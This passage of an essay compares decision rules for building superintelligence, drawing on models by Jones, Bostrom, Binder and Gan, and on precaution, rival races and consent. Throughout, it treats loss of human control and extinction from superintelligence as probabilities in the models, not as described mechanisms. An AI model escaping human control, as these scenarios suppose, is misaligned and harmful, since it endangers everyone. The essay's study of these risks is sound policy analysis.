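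(1 − p)B − pL

and this is above zero only if

p < B / (B + L)

Suppose p is 10 percent. A retired nurse considers only people alive today. She thinks success would give each of them 40 extra years of life on average, and failure would take away the 40 years they have left. B and L are then equal, so her break-even probability is 50 percent. The expected gain from building is 32 years per person, so she favours it.

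Her grandson also counts everybody who might be born later. He thinks extinction would be 99 times as bad as success would be good, which makes his break-even probability 1 percent. He is firmly against building, though he accepts his grandmother's 10 percent.

The demand for a guarantee fits this formula only if L is infinitely larger than B, so that the break-even probability is zero. But humanity could still die out in a war or a pandemic if it never built superintelligence. Both choices would then carry some chance of an infinite loss, and we would have to compare the two chances.

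### What a delay has to achieve

People can also wait. If waiting lowers the risk from p<sub>0</sub> to p<sub>1</sub> and costs c, it beats building now when

(p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)(B + L) > c

About 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year. On the nurse's assumptions, each person who dies before the AI is built misses 40 extra years, so a year's delay loses an average of about 0.3 years of life per person. B + L is 80 years, so she should wait another year whenever that would lower the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Even someone keen to build can therefore have good reason to wait.

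Her grandson wouldn't build at a 10 percent risk anyway, so he has to compare waiting with never building. A delay is worthwhile for him only if it eventually brings the risk far enough below 1 percent to make up for the delay's downsides.

The case for a temporary halt therefore depends on whether control can be improved. If control is strictly impossible, p<sub>1</sub> equals p<sub>0</sub>, and the halt only postpones the same choice. Yampolskiy thinks the risk is both extremely high and impossible to reduce, which supports never building advanced AI. If the risk were impossible to reduce but only 1 percent, the nurse would build at once.

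The formula leaves out the value of the years people would live during a delay. If somebody is bound to build superintelligence eventually and it will almost certainly kill everyone, a ten-year halt gives eight billion people up to ten more years of life. Those years are worth a lot, even if nobody learns anything about control during the halt.

Waiting can also help people find out how large the risk is. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be zero or 20 percent, and the break-even probability is 5 percent. The average risk is 10 percent, so people shouldn't build. If they learned from five years of research which figure was right, they could build if it was zero and abstain if it was 20 percent, even though the research had made nothing safer.

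### Extra income against extinction

The economist Charles Jones tried to measure the benefits of AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simple model, each year of running AI makes people 10 percent richer but also carries a fixed chance of human extinction. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

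People should run the AI only while the growth rate divided by the yearly risk exceeds that multiple. At a risk of 1 percent a year, the ratio is ten, so they should start. At 2 percent, the ratio is five, and they should never switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both risks, but they show how sensitive the answer is to the level of risk.

As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them relative to money, so at some point they should stop running the AI. When they should stop depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. With an extinction risk of 1 percent a year, people should then run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2 and the risk is the same, they should stop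 after four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent chance of extinction.

In Jones's second model, people take the whole risk at once when they adopt the AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction they should accept.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite income | Infinite income and half the death rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
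| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, someone would refuse infinite income over an 8 percent risk of extinction because well-being has a ceiling. If life today is worth six units, no amount of money can make it worth more than seven. Infinite income would therefore add one unit and extinction would take away six, so the break-even probability would be one in seven. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would provide part of that gain anyway, which halves the break-even probability to about 7 percent.

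Longer lives have no such ceiling in this model, so people should accept far more risk for them. The effect of caring more about the future also depends on whether AI extends lives. With infinite income and γ at 2, Jones finds that discounting future well-being less cuts the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if AI only raises incomes. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too.

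That last result calls for some scepticism because the model assumes that without AI the death rate would stay the same forever. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate within two centuries, gambling on AI would only bring that improvement forward, and someone who cares about the distant future would have little reason to risk extinction for that.

Jones leaves out safety research and the option of waiting for it to lower the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include pauses, and after a 2025 correction to the code, the results favoured some pauses. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He notes that many people think the chance of extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

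### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) rejects Hunt and Yampolskiy's comparison with Russian roulette. A healthy person who plays roulette could stay safe by not playing. Bostrom thinks people without superintelligence are more like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a well-aligned superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing.

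He considers only people alive today and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Building it would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 percent. If success raised their remaining years only from 40 to 60, that chance would have to be below 33 percent.

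Bostrom's numbers are so much higher than Jones's mainly because he assumes a much larger fall in the death rate. Neither paper shows that superintelligence would lower the death rate that much.

Bostrom then asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. In the table below, a yearly fall of 10 percent means that a risk of 20 percent drops to 18 percent after a year. Each cell gives two answers, the first with all future years valued equally and the second with them discounted by 3 percent a year.

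| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Build now / build now | Build now / never | Build now / never |
| 1% | Build now / build now | Build now / 29 years | 14 years / 93 years |
| 10% | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9 years / 11 years | 16 years / 17 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years / 2.6 years | 3.9 years / 3.9 years | 4.8 years / 4.9 years |

Discounting makes the nurse's kind of reasoning more cautious, because most of those 1,400 years are far in the future. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the break-even probability falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. If life after superintelligence were also much better than life today, Bostrom finds that discounting could have the opposite effect, because people would be impatient for it to begin.

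Even without discounting, never building is the best choice in Bostrom's model if the risk is 99 percent and nobody can reduce it. Yampolskiy could therefore accept all of Bostrom's assumptions about longer lives and still support a permanent ban, so the two disagree mostly about the size of the risk.

Bostrom advises moving quickly until people can build advanced AI, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest during the pause, because researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. He would also base the length of the pause on test results. MIRI would object that having such a system in the laboratory is already dangerous.

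### Whether future generations count

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out people who don't exist yet, and including them changes the answer a great deal. Most people alive today will die within a century whatever happens, but humanity may well survive. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk from AI with the risk that something else ends humanity in the meantime.

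If the risk from AI is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the optimal wait in Bostrom's undiscounted model is eight months, because each person in the model has a 2.5 percent chance of dying every year. If we care only about humanity's survival, and other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction each year, the same method gives a wait of about 29 years. By then the risk from AI would be just under 1 percent.

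Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people should accept more risk than that, even if they value their own survival. Giving them better safety techniques might not always reduce the danger, because they could use the improvement to build sooner.

One commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that, under Bostrom's method, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that we probably wouldn't be here if they had. Another pointed out that people want things a count of life-years leaves out, such as a good life for their children or a world that doesn't end.

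Bostrom replied that he studies the narrow view because it might be one part of a more complicated view, and that he doesn't endorse it as the whole truth. This is a fair way to do philosophy, and it means the 97 percent is not his recommendation. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom still holds him responsible for what he chose to publish first. Bostrom's early work helped make future generations central to this subject, and Haggstrom says the thought of policymakers getting hold of the new paper gives him nightmares.

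### Rules that need no exact probability

Since nobody can agree on p, a rule that doesn't use it is appealing. The simplest is to pick the choice whose worst outcome is least bad. Under this rule, if the worst outcome of building is extinction and the worst outcome of abstaining is life much as it is now, people should abstain.

The political philosopher John Rawls thought this rule made sense only when the probabilities are very uncertain, the worst outcome is intolerable, and people care little about what they could gain above the minimum. Superintelligence fits the first two conditions well. The third depends on who is choosing. In Jones's model with γ at 2, even infinite income adds only a sixth to the value of life, so a healthy person with a good income might meet the third condition, but someone dying of cancer at 35 would not, because they care a great deal about a possible cure.

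Another rule is to avoid ruin, meaning a loss that someone can't recover from, because expected value is a poor guide when such a loss is possible. If a gambler stakes all her money on a coin toss with a 60 percent chance of doubling it and a 40 percent chance of losing it, her expected wealth rises. But if she does this ten times in a row, she has a 99.4 percent chance of ending up with nothing.

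The case for the rule is strongest when a gamble is repeated. Launching superintelligence would be less like the gambler's tosses if it were a single gamble that made people permanently safer. An absolute version of the rule would also forbid anything with the slightest chance of causing extinction, so in practice people need a threshold below which they ignore the risk. To apply that threshold, they need at least a rough estimate of the probability.

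A more moderate rule of catastrophic precaution requires protective measures once there is credible evidence that an activity could cause a catastrophe, even if nobody can calculate how likely that is. The measures should be proportionate to the danger. Fairly weak evidence might justify limits on testing, while a worldwide ban would need stronger evidence.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to strong precautionary rules because they can forbid every option, including the precaution. A ban on superintelligence might leave people without a defence against a new virus. Bostrom worries that the system needed to enforce a pause might drift towards totalitarianism, and Dean Ball warned in The Cognitive Revolution's debate that strict licensing could leave a small group in charge of everyone else. If these outcomes are also credible catastrophes, the rule forbids both building superintelligence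 and banning it.

Supporters of precaution can reply that the dangers aren't equally severe or well supported, and that people have overthrown tyrannies and recovered from terrible epidemics. But this reply requires comparing likelihoods and losses, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

Placing the burden of proof on developers also removes the need to agree on p, because it determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Tegmark compared AI that improves AI to "gain-of-function" research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Governments require special laboratories and advance permission for that work, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently. Ball answered that the burden falls on anyone who says this technology will break the historical pattern, and that they should meet a higher standard of evidence.

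How much proof to require depends on which mistake would be worse, and by how much. If the loss from failure (L) is 19 times the benefit of success (B), the break-even probability of failure is 5 percent, and developers should have to make people at least 95 percent confident in control. If the loss is 999 times the benefit, they should have to reach 99.9 percent. Anyone who sets a burden of proof is therefore making a judgement about B and L, even if it is unstated.

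### Rivals who build anyway

*Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* calls the assumption that society makes this decision together "a big if". A company or country that decides not to build advanced AI can't assume that nobody else will build it.

Suppose the loss from a catastrophe is 19 times the benefit of AI, and the benefit is the same whoever provides it. A careful company would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless rival would have a 20 percent chance. Assume that if both build, their risks are independent and either company's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

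| Who builds | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value, if B is 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 0% | 0 |
| Only the careful company | 10% | −1 |
| Only the rival | 20% | −3 |
| Both | 28% | −4.6 |

If the rival is sure to build unless the careful company builds first, the careful company should build, even though the expected value is negative. If building first wouldn't stop the rival, building only makes things worse. People who say "we must build it before China does" need to explain how building it first would prevent China from building it too. The best result is for nobody to build, but that requires each side to trust that the other has stopped.

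Tegmark, like Yampolskiy, thinks the American and Chinese governments could both want this for selfish reasons. He told Ball that the two countries are in two races, one for economic and military power, which they can win with tools they control, and another to release something nobody can control. He doubts that the Chinese Communist Party would let a company build a system that could overthrow the Party. Lord Hunt reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it.

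An imperfect ban can still reduce the danger. For example, if someone is certain to build advanced AI without a ban, and their risk of failure is 20 percent, the total risk is 20 percent. A ban might cut the chance of anyone building to 30 percent but leave only the most reckless developers, whose risk is 40 percent. The total risk would then be 12 percent. If the ban left a 60 percent chance of anyone building, the total would be 24 percent, which is higher than with no ban. Bostrom thinks a pause could push work into secret programmes or the military, where fewer outsiders can see it.

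He worries less about a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead on safety work, because such a pause needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up. He also thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) studies how much safety a leader in AI development could get from a limited lead. His scenario uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, the leader would then take 18 months to build AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75 percent chance of permanently losing control along the way. A rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped,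 so the leader has at most 30 months in total.

In Gan's scenario, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the monthly limit. If a laboratory used all its computing power for safety research, it could halve the risk every 2.9 months and meet the limit in about 17 months. If the research were half as productive, it would need about 34 months, which is longer than the leader has. A regulator therefore can't promise that both the risk limit and the deadline will be met without knowing how productive safety research is.

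A laboratory can delay more easily when computing power is growing. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a laboratory that starts a year late can repeat its original progress with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. If research is just productive enough for this plan to fulfil both promises, the risk falls from 75 to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

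This would be a large improvement, but 8 percent is still far more risk than any safety regulator would accept. The scenario also assumes that the laboratory would spend the extra computing power on safety. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI might advance explosively once the pause ends.

### Substitutes and second thoughts

The break-even formula assumes that people who don't build superintelligence get nothing in return. Narrow AI could provide some of the same benefits with much less danger. If it provides a share s of them at negligible risk, superintelligence is worth building only if

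p < (1 − s)B / (B + L)

The nurse accepted a 10 percent risk because her break-even probability was 50 percent. If narrow AI could give people 90 percent of the extra years, her break-even probability would fall to 5 percent. The 10 percent risk would then be too high, and she would side with her grandson.

Tegmark's example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helps researchers find drugs. Bostrom accepts that treatments for ageing developed without superintelligence could justify a long wait. He thinks waiting 50 years to launch might make sense if people were confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years. That wait would then lead to fewer extra deaths than a ten-year wait at current death rates.

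However, the substitute has to remain available under a ban. Ball expects that by about 2030 a system will have solved the outstanding problems in mathematics and sped up much of science, without posing the dangers Tegmark fears. He thinks a legal definition of superintelligence could easily cover that system and forbid it. If so, the ban would remove many of the benefits that make it acceptable to forgo superintelligence.

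Another advantage of abstention is that people can reverse it. If they don't build this year, they can build next year, but they can't undo extinction. This makes waiting more attractive when the two choices look about equally good and people expect to learn something useful.

But waiting is also irreversible for the people who die in the meantime. Bostrom fears the wait could become permanent for everyone else too. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each group might sensibly prefer to wait a few more decades, and its successors might do the same.

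### Who has to agree

The comparison with surgery works badly here. A patient with heart disease can accept a dangerous operation because she is risking her own life. Launching superintelligence would be like operating on everyone, including people who feel well and have refused.

Haggstrom therefore thinks that building advanced AI should require people's informed consent. He accepts that requiring it from everyone on Earth would amount to a ban, so he asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most people wouldn't accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Tegmark cites a poll in which 95 percent of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence, but people can oppose a race without wanting superintelligence never to be built.

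In reply to a similar objection, Bostrom said that analysing a patient's options doesn't take the decision away from the patient. This is true, but it leaves open how eight billion people with different interests would decide. In Jones's model, poor people should accept more risk because extra income would do more for them. In Bostrom's, the old and the seriously ill should usually want an earlier launch than the young and healthy.

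A majority vote would therefore leave some people exposed to a danger they had refused, or without a treatment they would have risked everything to get. Haggstrom's rule has the advantage that no company could make this choice for everyone. It would also give a vote to people who have never used a computer, though not to people who haven't been born yet.
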